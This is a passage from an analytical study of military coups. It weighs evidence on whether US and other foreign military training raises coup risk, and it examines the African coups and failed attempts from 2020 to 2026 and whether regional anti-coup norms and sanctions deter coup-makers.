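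One argument is that foreign military training affects an army's ability to stage a coup differently from other aid. A government that receives money or weapons can shift some of its own funds to a force that rivals the army, but it can't take back what its officers have learned. During the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein accepted advanced weapons but refused to send soldiers abroad to learn to use them.

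Training also brings prestige and contacts, which may matter more than skill if Singh is right that officers follow whoever they expect others to follow. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led Mali's 2012 coup, wore a US Marine Corps pin and had become well known to ordinary soldiers by teaching them English. Three of the four junior officers who started the Gambia's 1994 coup had attended officer training in the United States a few years earlier.

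### Opposite results from similar data

The first large study, published by Ruby and Gibler in 2010 and summarised by Böhmelt and colleagues, supported the values argument. Ruby and Gibler concluded that American training makes foreign militaries more democratic and their countries more stable. They counted the foreign officers, usually senior, who attended US war colleges and found fewer coups in countries that had sent more of them.

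Savage and Caverley found the reverse. They used IMET records for 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, which cover both junior and senior officers, and added a counter-terrorism programme in some tests. Soldiers carried out or backed coup attempts in 286 country-years. These attempts occurred in 2.7% of country-years without IMET and 5.3% of those with it.

They then adjusted for income, growth, democracy, civil war, rival armed forces, the time since the last coup and other factors. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the number of students still roughly doubled the predicted coup risk. Savage writes in *Europe is training military forces in weak states* that this raises an average country's risk from 1% to 2% a year. The link also held among democracies alone, where the values argument should be strongest.

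Two further results fit their theory. Other American military aid had no significant effect on coups, which they attribute to governments protecting themselves with the money it frees. Training also had no relationship with coups that lacked military backing, whereas one might expect more coups of every kind if IMET merely went to unstable countries. But by their figures, only about 35 country-years had non-military coups, so this test could easily have missed a real difference.

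### How selection could produce either result

The United States tends to train officers from countries that face rebels or terrorists, or that have recently become democracies, and such countries may have more coups even without the training.

Suppose there are 1,000 country-years in fragile states, where the risk of a coup is 6%, and 1,000 in stable states, where it is 2%. Suppose also that the United States trains officers in 80% of the fragile country-years and 20% of the stable ones, and that the training has no effect on the risk of a coup.

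| | Fragile | Stable | Coups | Coup rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With training | 800 | 200 | 52 | 5.2% |
| Without training | 200 | 800 | 28 | 2.8% |

The gap is almost the same as the one in Savage and Caverley's unadjusted data. Their adjustments should remove much of a gap like this, but only to the extent that the published measures capture why American officials chose a country for training.

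Selection can also hide a harmful effect. The United States often suspends training after a coup, and Savage and Caverley found that countries with a recent coup received less of it. Rulers who distrust their officers may also refuse to send them abroad, or try to counter foreign influence, as President Evo Morales of Bolivia did by opening a military school. These choices would concentrate training in countries at lower risk of coups and make it look less harmful than it is.

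Ruby and Gibler's result has a similar weakness. Savage and Caverley point out that home governments paid for most of the officers in that study to attend. Governments that can afford American war colleges are likely to be richer and more secure than those that rely on aid, so their countries might have had fewer coups even without the training.

The second kind of selection takes place inside each army. Governments and American officials pick students partly for their leadership potential, and an officer with a promising career is also better placed to lead a coup. Savage and Caverley answer that this selection can't explain their result, because an army with more ambitious officers doesn't receive more training places. This is a good answer for comparisons between countries, but it doesn't help with claims about individual coup leaders.

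### Better records and weaker results

*Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022) presents a much fuller dataset, IMTAD-USA. It covers 34 programmes and more than 2.3 million trainees between 1999 and 2016, or 971,054 without the country-wide programmes in Afghanistan and Iraq, according to PRI's *Undemocratic shifts in state control* (2022). When McLauchlin and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, IMET was the only programme associated with more coups.

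This fits poorly with the capability argument. Savage and Caverley chose IMET as the hardest test of their theory because it teaches civilian control, and they expected a stronger link in programmes that put less emphasis on values. The new data show no such link. The choice of students doesn't easily explain why IMET differs from the other programmes, since the Regional Centers for Security Studies also take senior officers and showed no connection with coups. Perhaps long courses that bring young officers together matter more than seminars for their superiors. But coups were rare in these years, so a moderate effect of the smaller programmes would be hard to detect.

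A doctoral dissertation at George Mason University, *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, found no link between training and coups, even for IMET, in data from 1991 to 2012. It argues that earlier researchers were misled by mixing Cold War and later years. It also examines Jordan, which has had a great deal of training and many of the usual risk factors but no coup attempt for half a century, and credits the royal court's handling of competing interests. Jordan shows that heavy training needn't lead to a coup, but even if training doubled a small risk of coups, many heavily trained countries would still avoid them.

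The disagreement over IMET itself is harder to explain, because the studies cover overlapping periods. The dissertation attributes it to poor and inconsistent records. The small number of coups in the data probably contributes too, since adding or dropping a few cases can change the result.

### Military academies

If training raises the risk of coups by putting officers in contact with one another, schools at home should have the same effect as courses abroad. Böhmelt and colleagues tested this with data on military academies from 1950 to 2004. Having an academy was associated with a yearly risk of a coup attempt about 1.8 percentage points higher. Coup attempts took place in 4.8% of the country-years in the data.

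In Thailand, officers from one academy class formed the core of the group behind the 1981 coup attempt, and officers from another class led the 1991 coup. Shared schooling can also keep an army from fighting itself. A Lebanese officer said that "officers who graduate the same year cannot shoot at each other".

The timing also fits, since graduates need at least 15 years to reach command of a battalion. Countries that had an academy one year earlier had about twice the odds of a coup attempt, while those that had one 19 years earlier had about 3.6 times the odds. Still, countries with old academies differ from others in many ways, and states with strong armies are more likely to found academies.

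Böhmelt and colleagues conclude that the danger lies mostly in non-democracies. Their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. When they analysed democracies separately, the estimated effect on the odds was slightly larger than in autocracies, but with only 32 attempts it was too uncertain to be statistically significant. They showed that academies go with more coups in autocracies, not that the relative increase is smaller in democracies. (The absolute increase is probably smaller, because democracies have fewer coups to begin with.)

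### What the courses teach

Counting students doesn't distinguish a course on jungle warfare from one on military law. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) compared courses by content, using records of 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas. This American school for Latin American soldiers was founded in Panama in 1946, and after the Cuban Revolution it taught far more counterinsurgency, meaning how to fight rebels at home. They found that counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare strengthened civilian control.

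This may help explain why studies that combine all courses disagree. It also suggests that military skill is less dangerous than the idea of whom to use it against, since both kinds of course make officers more capable. The courses may not be the cause, though, because governments facing guerrillas have more reason to request counterinsurgency training and also depend more on their armies, which Finer saw as an opening for intervention. The Cuban Revolution helps separate these explanations because it changed what the school taught for reasons outside most of the countries concerned. But it also alarmed their officers, which could have made coups more likely whatever the school taught.

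Martin and Romero (2024), in *The (Unintended?) Effects of US Military Training During the Cold War*, studied the same school in 18 countries. Training 100 more officers over five years, not counting generals, was associated with a score about 0.2 points lower on a democracy scale from −10 to 10. Training enlisted soldiers made no measurable difference. The number of officers trained did not clearly affect whether a country counted as a democracy. Martin and Romero conclude that repression grew and democracy slowly weakened, but that graduates did not promptly stage coups after returning home.

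The researchers also matched named graduates to the districts they later commanded. In Argentina under the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, reports of forced disappearances were 33 percentage points more likely in areas under a graduate's command, though these areas did not have more operations against guerrillas. This comparison is much closer to like with like because the other commanders served the same government at the same time. But it measures what officers did to civilians under a junta that wanted this repression, so we can't infer from it whether training makes officers turn on their superiors.

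### The list of trained coup leaders

Public argument about training relies mostly on examples of individual officers. The Journalist's Resource lists Sanogo and Egypt's Abdel Fattah el-Sisi among American-trained officers who took power, and The Nation adds Isaac Zida of Burkina Faso. Savage and Caverley describe a failed plotter, Lamin Sanneh. American officials have acknowledged working with the other four officers in the table.

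| Officer | Coup or attempt | American training |
|---|---|---|
| Amadou Sanogo | Mali, 2012 | English, intelligence and infantry courses |
| Abdel Fattah el-Sisi | Egypt, 2013 | A year at the Army War College |
| Isaac Zida | Burkina Faso, 2014 | Military courses |
| Lamin Sanneh | The Gambia, 2014 (failed) | A master's degree in security studies |
| Assimi Goïta | Mali, 2020 and 2021 | Exercises with American special forces |
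| Mamady Doumbouya | Guinea, 2021 | Special forces were training his unit when it left to stage the coup |
| Paul-Henri Damiba | Burkina Faso, January 2022 | Several exercises and courses |
| Moussa Barmou | Niger, 2023 (took part) | Courses at Fort Benning and the National Defense University |

The list shows that American training doesn't reliably prevent officers from joining coups. It can't show that training makes officers more likely to join them, because it leaves out those who stayed loyal, as Finer's evidence on motives does. To find out, we would need to know how many trained officers stayed loyal and how many untrained officers of the same rank did. According to the Cato Institute's *US Military Training Third World Coup Leaders Again*, leaders of the US military's Africa Command say they don't track officers after their courses.

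A hypothetical army shows how misleading a list of US-trained coup leaders can be. It has 1,000 officers, 50 of them rising stars. Over a career, a rising star has a 2% chance of leading a coup, and any other officer has a 0.1% chance. The army sends 40 of its rising stars to train in the United States, and the training doesn't change these chances. Trained officers are then 4% of the officer corps but 41% of the expected coup leaders.

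### Comparing officers with their peers

Studies that follow individual officers would help settle the dispute more than another comparison of countries. An army could nominate twice as many qualified officers as there are training places and choose among them by lottery. Researchers would then follow both the officers who were chosen and those who weren't for 15 or 20 years. Without a lottery, they could compare trained officers with academy classmates who had similar marks and postings and just missed selection.

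*Soft Training, Hard Repression*, a later version of Romero and Martin's paper, comes closest to this. It compares graduates of the School of the Americas with other commanders, treating the way armies assigned commanders to districts as close to random. A similar study of loyalty would need the names of trainees from many countries, and according to the George Mason dissertation, only the American government has that data.

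Even with the names, the study would have to be very large because coups are so rare. Suppose one in 1,000 eligible officers eventually helps to lead a coup, and training doubles that rate. Researchers would need about 23,500 trained officers and as many untrained ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

A smaller study could look instead at how officers behave once others have started a coup, since a single attempt forces dozens of commanders to choose whether to join or resist. If foreign-trained officers resisted more often than classmates in similar posts without that training, that would support the values argument. If they joined more often, that would support the capability argument, though researchers would still need to learn whether they joined out of conviction or because they were better at guessing who would win.

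## The African coups since 2020 as a series of cases

Soldiers took power in African countries eleven times between August 2020 and November 2025. Several of these countries share borders and enemies, and the press covered most of the coups closely, so the plotters' circumstances are fairly easy to compare.

In the table, S marks countries in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara where jihadist groups linked to al-Qaeda and Islamic State are fighting the governments. The last three columns show whether the army was losing many soldiers to insurgents or rebels, whether the ruler had prolonged his time in office, and whether the commander of a presidential guard took power.

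| Date | Country | New ruler | Heavy losses | Prolonged rule | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2020 | Mali (S) | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Yes | No | No |
| 20 April 2021 | Chad (S), disputed | General Mahamat Déby | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 24 May 2021 | Mali (S) | Colonel Assimi Goïta | Yes | No | No |
| 5 September 2021 | Guinea | Colonel Mamady Doumbouya | No | Yes | No |
| 25 October 2021 | Sudan | General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan | No | No | No |
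| 24 January 2022 | Burkina Faso (S) | Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba | Yes | No | No |
| 30 September 2022 | Burkina Faso (S) | Captain Ibrahim Traoré | Yes | No | No |
| 26 July 2023 | Niger (S) | General Abdourahamane Tiani | Yes, but attacks were falling | No | Yes |
| 30 August 2023 | Gabon | General Brice Oligui Nguema | No | Yes | Yes |
| 14 October 2025 | Madagascar | Colonel Michael Randrianirina | No | No | No |
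| 26 November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau, possibly staged | General Horta N'Tam | No | Disputed | No |

Whether Chad had a coup is disputed because President Idriss Déby had just died of wounds suffered at the front, so nobody overthrew him. But the constitution made the speaker of parliament his successor, and the army installed Déby's son instead. Sudan also extends into the Sahel, though jihadists played no part in its coup. Burhan, who already chaired the council that served as head of state, removed the civilian prime minister who shared power with him.

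Published totals differ mainly because they cover different regions and events. In August 2023, Chatham House's *Niger coup underlines challenge to democracy across West Africa* counted six coups in West Africa in three years. The same month, ICCT's *Unravelling the Niger coup and its implications for violent extremism* called Niger's coup the ninth, counting Central Africa and failed attempts as well. TRT World called the Guinea-Bissau coup the region's ninth since 2020, which matches the table only if "the region" includes Chad and Gabon.

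Soldiers also openly attempted coups and failed in Niger and Sudan in 2021, in Guinea-Bissau and São Tomé in 2022, in Sierra Leone in 2023 and in Benin in 2025. An exile led an armed attack in the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2024, and a former president's rebels attacked the capital of the Central African Republic in January 2021. The governments of Mali, Burkina Faso, the Gambia and Nigeria, among others, have announced plots that outsiders can't easily verify. In Sudan, the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary force that had helped Burhan take power, turned on his army in April 2023 and started a civil war.

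### Mali in 2020

Mali's first coup followed a failing war and months of protest. Jihadists killed about 50 soldiers at Indelimane in November 2019, and soldiers' families complained that the army was sending men to fight without proper equipment. In April 2020 the Constitutional Court overturned about 30 parliamentary election results, giving President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta's party more seats. From June, large crowds in the capital, Bamako, demanded that he resign. The security forces killed at least 11 people in July, and regional mediators failed to broker a deal.

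On 18 August soldiers mutinied at Kati, a garrison town about 15 km from Bamako where the 2012 coup had also begun. They drove into the capital to cheers and arrested Keïta and his prime minister. Around midnight Keïta resigned on television, saying he wanted no bloodshed.

After two months of protest, every officer knew that few people would defend President Keïta, so the colonels had less need to persuade the rest of the army than Lieutenant Arthur had in Ghana in 1967. The protests may also have made the coup look like a rescue, although the crowds had asked for Keïta's resignation, not military rule.

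Goïta's second coup had no such popular movement behind it. By May 2021 he was vice-president in an interim civilian-led government. When it dropped two of his fellow colonels from the cabinet, he had the president and prime minister arrested the same day. The officers had kept enough power to undo any decision that threatened them.

### Niger in 2023

Niger's coup began with the president's guard, which Tiani had commanded since 2011. In March 2021, the guard fought off an attempted coup about 48 hours before Mohamed Bazoum's inauguration as president, according to The Conversation's *What caused the coup in Niger?*. Relations between Tiani and Bazoum later soured, and Business Day's *A pragmatic stance towards the Niger junta could have serious repercussions* (2023) reported speculation that Bazoum was considering replacing Tiani.

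On the morning of 26 July 2023 Tiani's men detained Bazoum in his palace, but the rest of the army didn't immediately join them. James Barnett of the Hudson Institute thinks the government might have suppressed the mutiny if other units hadn't backed it late that evening, after hours of uncertainty. The plotters then announced on television that they had taken power. African Arguments' *Niger* (2023) noted that representatives of all the main forces, including the army and the special forces, appeared in the broadcast. The army's leaders said they wouldn't contest the coup because they wanted to avoid fighting. Tiani declared himself head of state on 28 July.

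Singh's coordination game would predict the army's explanation. The guard alone controlled the president, but it needed the other commanders to believe that resistance would split the army. Showing officers from each force together was a good way to persuade them.

Tiani said he had acted because the war was going badly. Yet Business Day reported that attacks and political violence had fallen by 39% in the six months before the coup, compared with the preceding six months. He may still have been sincere, since officers may judge a war over a longer period. But if the rumours were true, the threat to his job explains the timing better, because he would have had much less to lose by acting, like Idi Amin in 1971.

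### Comparing the conditions

All six Sahel coups in the table, and none of the other five, happened while the army was losing many soldiers. Losses were clearest as a cause in Burkina Faso, where jihadists killed about 50 gendarmes at Inata in November 2021. Damiba took power ten weeks later, promising to do better, and Traoré overthrew him in September 2022 for failing to. But the complete overlap between heavy losses and the Sahel makes it impossible to separate the effect of losses from that of anything else these countries share, such as weak states or the example of their neighbours.

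**Pay and equipment.** The best evidence that troops were poorly supplied also comes from Burkina Faso, where the gendarmes at Inata had run so short of food that they were hunting animals. Malian soldiers had similar complaints about equipment. In Madagascar, by contrast, an army unit joined young people protesting about water and power cuts.

Some of the overthrown presidents had prolonged their rule. Guinea's Alpha Condé changed the constitution and won a third term in 2020. In Gabon, the Bongo family had ruled for 56 years when the Republican Guard took over, minutes after officials declared Ali Bongo the winner of another election. But Niger's Mohamed Bazoum was in his first term, and Burkina Faso's Roch Kaboré was lawfully in his second.

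Generals led five of the coups, colonels or lieutenant colonels led five, and a captain led one. All five generals already held high positions, and at least two had a personal reason to act. Tiani may have been about to lose his command, and Burhan was under pressure to let a civilian take over as chair of his council. In Mali in 2020 and Burkina Faso, where anger about the war was greatest, the leaders held lower ranks.

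Guard commanders took power in Chad, Niger and Gabon. Gabon's guard commander, Oligui, was reportedly a cousin of President Bongo, so kinship didn't guarantee loyalty. In Guinea, a special forces unit that President Condé had created overthrew him. Burkina Faso disbanded its powerful presidential guard after the guard attempted a coup in 2015, but other officers led two coups in 2022. A strong guard may affect who can carry out a coup more than it helps prevent one, although a few cases can't establish this.

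### The doubtful coup in Guinea-Bissau

Guinea-Bissau voted on 23 November 2025, and both President Umaro Sissoco Embaló and his main rival, Fernando Dias, claimed victory. On 26 November, the day before officials were to publish the results, soldiers announced that they had deposed Embaló and stopped the electoral process. They also arrested Dias. Embaló told French media that he had lost power. According to Castanet's *Soldiers in Guinea-Bissau appear on state television saying they have seized power*, a group of civil society organisations accused Embaló of arranging a "simulated coup" to block the results. If he did arrange it, the takeover began as a self-coup.

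Embaló denies this, and later events don't clearly support either side. allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), a report by the French broadcaster RFI, says that a new constitution gave the president much more power, which seemed to favour Embaló if he was planning to return. He announced his candidacy, but in October 2026 the military authorities said it wasn't safe for him to come back and began removing his allies from the army and government. They then indefinitely postponed the election planned for December.

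The purge suggests that the generals were not acting for Embaló by then, though they may have been at the start. A president who asks his generals to stage a coup faces a commitment problem, because they have little reason to hand power back.

### Why the attempt in Benin failed

On 7 December 2025, eleven days after the coup in Guinea-Bissau, soldiers tried to overthrow Benin's president, Patrice Talon, who was due to step down the following April after two terms. International IDEA's *Benin* (2025) reports that the soldiers complained of insecurity in the north and the exclusion of opposition candidates from the coming elections. Like its northern neighbours, Benin had been losing soldiers to jihadists, who killed 28 in one attack in January 2025 and 54 in another that April.

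The commander of Talon's Republican Guard, Colonel Dieudonné Djimon Tévoédjrè, later described the night in an interview that Benin Web TV summarised. At 2.10 a.m. two generals reported that armed men were attacking their homes, and he put the guard on alert. Around 5 a.m. special forces under Lieutenant Colonel Pascal Tigri attacked the president's residence with armoured vehicles. The guard drove them off after 45 minutes of heavy fighting. The attackers then went to the television station, broadcast a brief announcement and withdrew to a military base at Togbin.

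By evening, a Nigerian aircraft had bombed the base. A French aircraft had provided reconnaissance, and French special forces from Ivory Coast helped clear the base afterwards. The regional bloc ECOWAS also sent troops. DW's *Benin* (2025) lists Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone as the contributors.

Sources disagree about how much the outside help mattered. In AFP's *200 W.African troops aiding Benin in post-coup 'clean-up'* (2025), Benin's foreign minister says the coup was "already a failure" when his government asked for help. Obasi's *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* gives Nigeria and ECOWAS much more of the credit. The guard saved Talon hours before the air strikes, which supports the minister on the most important point. But the minister also said the strikes were meant to destroy armoured vehicles and stop the plotters from taking the airport, so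 the plotters were still dangerous. He also had a political reason to credit his own army.

The conduct of the presidential guards may explain much of why the coup failed in Benin and succeeded in Niger. Benin's guard kept the president free, so he could call for help and officers had a government to rally behind. The broadcast came after the main attack had failed, and the foreign minister soon told reporters that much of the army was loyal. Niger's guard held the president prisoner. ECOWAS threatened to use force there but never did, and intervening would have meant fighting a largely united army.

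African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the Benin operation the first military intervention to stop a coup under a 1999 ECOWAS protocol. Plotters in countries near Nigeria may now expect to face Nigerian aircraft as well as their own army. But this one success doesn't show that Nigeria would act if a country's army had already sided with the plotters.

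### Front-line soldiers against Niger's junta

Tiani's government faced its own armed revolt on the night of 28 to 29 August 2026. Soldiers occupied Air Base 101, beside the airport in the capital, Niamey, and attacked the area around the presidential palace. The National's *Niger crushes mutiny attempt at key airbase* (2026) reported that state media put the number of soldiers in the hundreds. Many came from Tillabéri and Dosso, western regions with some of the worst jihadist violence.

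A special forces reconnaissance battalion played a central part. Tiani's government had created and trained it after the 2023 coup to fight jihadists, according to DW's *Niger* (2026).

The presidential guard defended the palace, but the mutineers outnumbered the guardsmen sent to retake the air base. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the mutineers held out for hours, until Russia's Africa Corps, a military force with about 200 to 300 men in Niger, attacked them on the ground and from the air. Loyal troops retook the base that evening. State television showed dozens of captured or dead soldiers, most of them very young.

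Accounts differ on whether the rebels took the television station. Benin Web TV's *Niger : une mutinerie de militaires matée à Niamey* says the guard stopped them, while The Insider's *МИД РФ* cites a source inside the junta who told the Financial Times that they held it briefly. The channel went off air for just over an hour, according to allAfrica's *Afrique*, but the rebels don't seem to have broadcast a message. Other units that might have sympathised therefore had little way of knowing how many soldiers had joined.

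The missing message also makes the rebels' aim uncertain. According to Journal du Mali's *Niger : la mutinerie qui a visé le cœur du pouvoir* (2026), the public evidence didn't yet establish an organised plan to take power. The attacks on the palace and the television station suggest a coup attempt, because soldiers who wanted only better conditions could have stayed at the air base.

Most analysts attribute the revolt to anger about the war. In 2025 jihadists killed more than 60 soldiers at Eknewane and more than 70 at Banibangou, and about a week before the revolt they reportedly killed at least 18 in Dosso. The coup scholar Salah Ben Hammou describes earlier warnings in *Niger's failed coup is a warning to the Sahel's military rulers* (The Conversation, 2026). In 2025 soldiers at Termit mutinied over living conditions and supplies, and detained the senior officers who flew in to negotiate.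 The same year, a junior officer openly challenged General Moussa Salaou Barmou, then a leading member of the junta, about the conduct of the war.

This evidence of grievance is better than most because it includes complaints made before the revolt. But the analysts have inferred the motives of the rebels mainly from where the rebels had served. The government instead blamed foreign powers, particularly France, but published no convincing evidence.

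Ben Hammou thinks the revolt is part of a cycle in which officers take power because a war is going badly, fail to win it and concentrate power in fewer hands, and the soldiers doing the fighting then turn against them. Burkina Faso went through this cycle in eight months in 2022. But Goïta has held power in Mali since 2020 and Traoré in Burkina Faso since 2022, so a failing war doesn't quickly bring down every junta.

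### How the juntas protect themselves

Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have formed an alliance, left ECOWAS and adopted much the same protections. The table draws mostly on an analysis by allAfrica.

| | Mali | Burkina Faso | Niger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purges | Arrest of two generals and more than 50 others after an alleged plot in August 2025; forced retirements that December | Arrests after several alleged plots | Arrests after the August 2026 revolt; dismissal of the chief of staff |
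| Political parties | Banned in 2025 | Dissolved in January 2026 | Dissolved in 2025 |
| Ruler's term | Five years, renewable without an election | Five years from 2024 | Five years from 2025, renewable |
| Foreign protector | Russia | Russia | Russia |

Tiani dismissed Barmou as chief of staff on 11 September 2026, two weeks after the revolt, and DW relayed a report that Barmou was under house arrest. An opponent of the junta told DW that about 40 officers and non-commissioned officers were in custody. This fits Koga's argument that dictators purge when a failed coup has weakened their rivals. But the arrests can't remove the danger of another revolt if whole units are angry, because Tiani needs those units at the front.

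By September 2026 Tiani's government had provisionally stripped 25 people of their nationality, according to Human Rights Watch's *Niger* (2026), and it still held Bazoum without trial. These measures make it harder for civilians to organise against the junta but don't address soldiers' complaints. The three juntas have also abolished political parties without building one of their own, which may shorten their rule, since Geddes and colleagues associated having a party with staying in power longer.

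Russian troops helped more directly in August. A foreign force can't easily take the presidency for itself, and its men have no classmates among the rebels. But the revolt doesn't clearly show whether Russia would defend Tiani, because the rebels had occupied the base where Africa Corps has its headquarters, and the Russians had to protect themselves. According to The Insider, a former Nigerien diplomat told the New York Times that the rebels held some of the Russians hostage, though neither government has confirmed this.

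Foreign protection can also fail. In April 2026 jihadists and Tuareg separatists drove Russian forces out of Kidal in northern Mali, and an offensive that reached Bamako killed the defence minister, Sadio Camara. When Russian troops fire on Nigerien soldiers, they also damage the juntas' claim to have restored national independence.

The measures that protect Tiani may be making the problem inside Niger's army worse. According to AllAfrica's analysis, his former guard unit gets the best equipment and the safest postings, while regular units on the borders lose men. Soldiers at the front can easily see this favouritism, and they are still dying. AP's *Armed Group Kills 13 Soldiers in Western Niger Attack, Defense Ministry Says* (2026) reported that gunmen killed 13 members of the National Guard at an outpost in western Niger on 26 November 2026.

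### What eleven linked cases can show

Africa's 54 states had eleven coups in the six years from 2020 to 2025, a rate of 3.4% per country-year, compared with about 2% worldwide since 1950. Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger, Chad and Mauritania, the Sahel states that formed a regional security group in 2014, had six coups in 30 country-years, or 20%. The other 49 states had a rate of 1.7%. Even this comparison overstates how much being in the Sahel explains, because people single out the region partly for its coups.

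The eleven cases also aren't independent. Goïta led two of them, and Traoré could overthrow Damiba only because Damiba had taken power first. Later plotters could see that neighbouring juntas had survived. Counting each coup as a separate test of a theory would therefore make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Even a short series of cases can refute simple rules. Coups happened in Guinea and Gabon without an insurgency, and in Niger in 2023 while attacks were falling. Detailed cases can also establish the order of events. In Benin, for example, the guard won before the foreign aircraft arrived.

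What the series can't show is how often the same conditions lead to no coup. Several countries near the coup states had some of them:

- In Senegal, President Macky Sall tried to postpone the election due in February 2024, after years of deadly protests. The Constitutional Council overruled him, an opposition candidate won in March, and the army stayed out of it.
- Ghana had five successful coups between 1966 and 1981, borders Burkina Faso and defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022. The opposition won the 2024 election and took office normally.
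- In Ivory Coast, President Alassane Ouattara won a disputed third term in 2020 and a fourth in 2025.
- Nigeria has fought jihadists since 2009, and some of its soldiers mutinied over poor weapons in 2014. It has had no successful coup since 1993.

These countries are evidence against explanations that rely on a single condition, but a combination of conditions could still explain the coups. Senegal and Ghana have lost far fewer soldiers to jihadists than Mali or Niger. Nigeria's losses are comparable, but it is a much larger and richer state than Mali or Niger.

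A statistical study that included the years without coups in every African country would help, but the personal conditions would be hard to record. For example, to judge how dangerous it is for a president to replace the head of his guard, we would need to know how many presidents did so without trouble, and those dismissals rarely make the news.

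## Whether penalties and public opinion restrain coup-makers

The officers who took power in Africa after 2020 broke rules that African governments had agreed on two decades earlier. Under this anti-coup norm, regional bodies and foreign governments condemn and penalise anyone who takes power by coup. Unlike prison or execution, which punish failed plotters, these penalties fall on plotters who succeed. In the teaching model, they lower the value of ruling, so they could deter even an army that is certain to win.

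### What the rules require

In July 2000, African heads of state adopted the Organization of African Unity's *Declaration on the Framework for an OAU Response to Unconstitutional Changes* (2000), usually called the Lomé Declaration, which set out a common response to coups. ECOWAS's *Protocol A/SP1/12/01 on Democracy and Good Governance* (2001) committed the West African bloc's members to "zero tolerance" for power obtained or kept by unconstitutional means. The African Union, which replaced the Organization of African Unity in 2002, added stricter penalties in its *African Charter on Democracy, Elections and Governance* (2007), in force since February 2012. The United States has a similar rule in Section 7008 of its annual foreign aid legislation, which the Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025) traces to the 1980s.

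| Rule | What triggers it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Lomé Declaration | A coup, mercenary attack or rebellion that replaces an elected government, or a government's refusal to leave after losing a free election | Condemnation and suspension at once; after six months, targeted sanctions such as visa bans |
| ECOWAS protocol | An abrupt end to democracy, or massive human rights violations | Optional sanctions, up to suspension from decision-making bodies |
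| African Charter | The same events as the Lomé Declaration, plus constitutional changes that infringe the principles of democratic change of government | Suspension if diplomacy fails; coup-makers may not stand in the elections that restore democracy or hold political office |
| Section 7008 | A coup in which the military removes a "duly elected" head of government, or plays a decisive role in doing so | No direct aid to the government until an elected one takes office, with exceptions |

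The African Union charter's ban on coup-makers standing for election could be its strongest penalty, because it would deny them a lawful way to keep the power they seized. The charter also obliges states to try or extradite coup-makers, which should discourage coups but may also give a junta a reason never to leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* notes that most coup leaders delay elections or use them to keep power, especially if they see no way out of office except death or prison.

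Another weakness is that the Lomé Declaration, the charter's clause on coups and the American law protect only elected leaders. When Traoré overthrew Damiba in Burkina Faso, for example, the African Union had already suspended the country because of Damiba's own coup. The second coup therefore cost its plotters very little extra. This may be one reason why sanctions failed to prevent repeated coups in Sudan, Mali and Burkina Faso, a failure noted by Soumahoro (2023), in *Why aren't sanctions preventing coups in Africa?*

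### The fall in coups after 2000

Souaré's *The African Union as a norm entrepreneur on military coups d'état* (2014) counted 88 successful military coups in Africa between 1952 and 2012. Of these, 63 happened before 1990 (about 1.7 a year), 15 in the decade between then and the Lomé Declaration (about 1.4 a year), and 10 after the declaration (about 0.8 a year). Soumahoro gives higher rates for the earlier periods but the same 0.8 a year for 2000 to 2019. Daily Maverick, using Powell and Thyne's data, reported that attempts also fell, from about four a year before 2000 to under 1.5 afterwards.

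Powell, Lasley and Schiel (2016), in *Combating Coups d'état in Africa, 1950–2014*, concluded that the African Union's policy against coups had contributed to their decline, and that its effect was larger than that of the end of the Cold War. They also found that the policy worked no less well against states over which the union had little leverage. They took this as a sign of the policy's strength, but we would also expect it if something else had reduced coups everywhere. If sanctions caused the decline, they should have deterred plotters most where sanctions would hurt most. The finding fits better with an effect of the policy if officers complied for another reason, for example because they expected their colleagues to think a coup had become unacceptable.

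Faster economic growth is one rival explanation for the decline in African coup attempts, but it probably accounts for only a small part of it. Gassebner and colleagues found that slow growth reliably went with more coups. By their average estimate, though, even growth four percentage points higher in all 54 African states would have prevented only about 0.4 attempts a year, while the actual fall was at least 2.5 a year. Growth may matter more in Africa than in the world as a whole.

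More open politics is harder to rule out as a cause of the decline in coups. ACCORD lists it beside the African Union's role among the explanations scholars offered before 2020. Many African countries introduced multiparty elections in the 1990s, shortly before the Lomé Declaration, and the leaders who accepted elections at home also wrote the rules against coups. Coups had already started to become less common before the declaration. The coup trap could then have worked in reverse, with each year without a coup lowering the risk in the next. The timing suggests that the norm helped, but it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the norm rather than these other changes.

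The norm may also have influenced what officers did after winning. *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups* (Yekple and Mitkov, 2026) reports that many African coups after the Cold War eventually led to elections, and that between 2002 and 2020 coup leaders held power for a median of 22 days before transferring it. Officers don't always leave after a transfer. In Egypt in 2013, the army immediately installed an interim civilian president, but General Sisi became president the next year.

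Scholars also disagree about whether these coups made democracy more likely. In *Are coups good for democracy?*, Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues defend their analysis against Michael Miller, who disputes their conclusion only for coups after 1989. They compared different years within each regime, while Miller would compare different years within each country, even when the regime had changed.

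### How penalties have varied since 2020

| Case | Response | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Mali, 2020 and 2021 | Suspension and economic sanctions | The junta postponed the election planned for February 2024 |
| Chad, 2021 | No suspension by the African Union | Déby won a contested election in 2024 |
| Niger, 2023 | Economic sanctions and a threat of force that ECOWAS didn't carry out | The junta gave itself at least five more years in 2025 |
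| Gabon, 2023 | Suspension by the African Union and the Central African bloc | Oligui left the army and won the 2025 election |
| Madagascar, 2025 | Condemnation at first | The southern African bloc later accepted Randrianirina |
| Benin, 2025 | Nigerian air strikes and ECOWAS troops | The coup failed |

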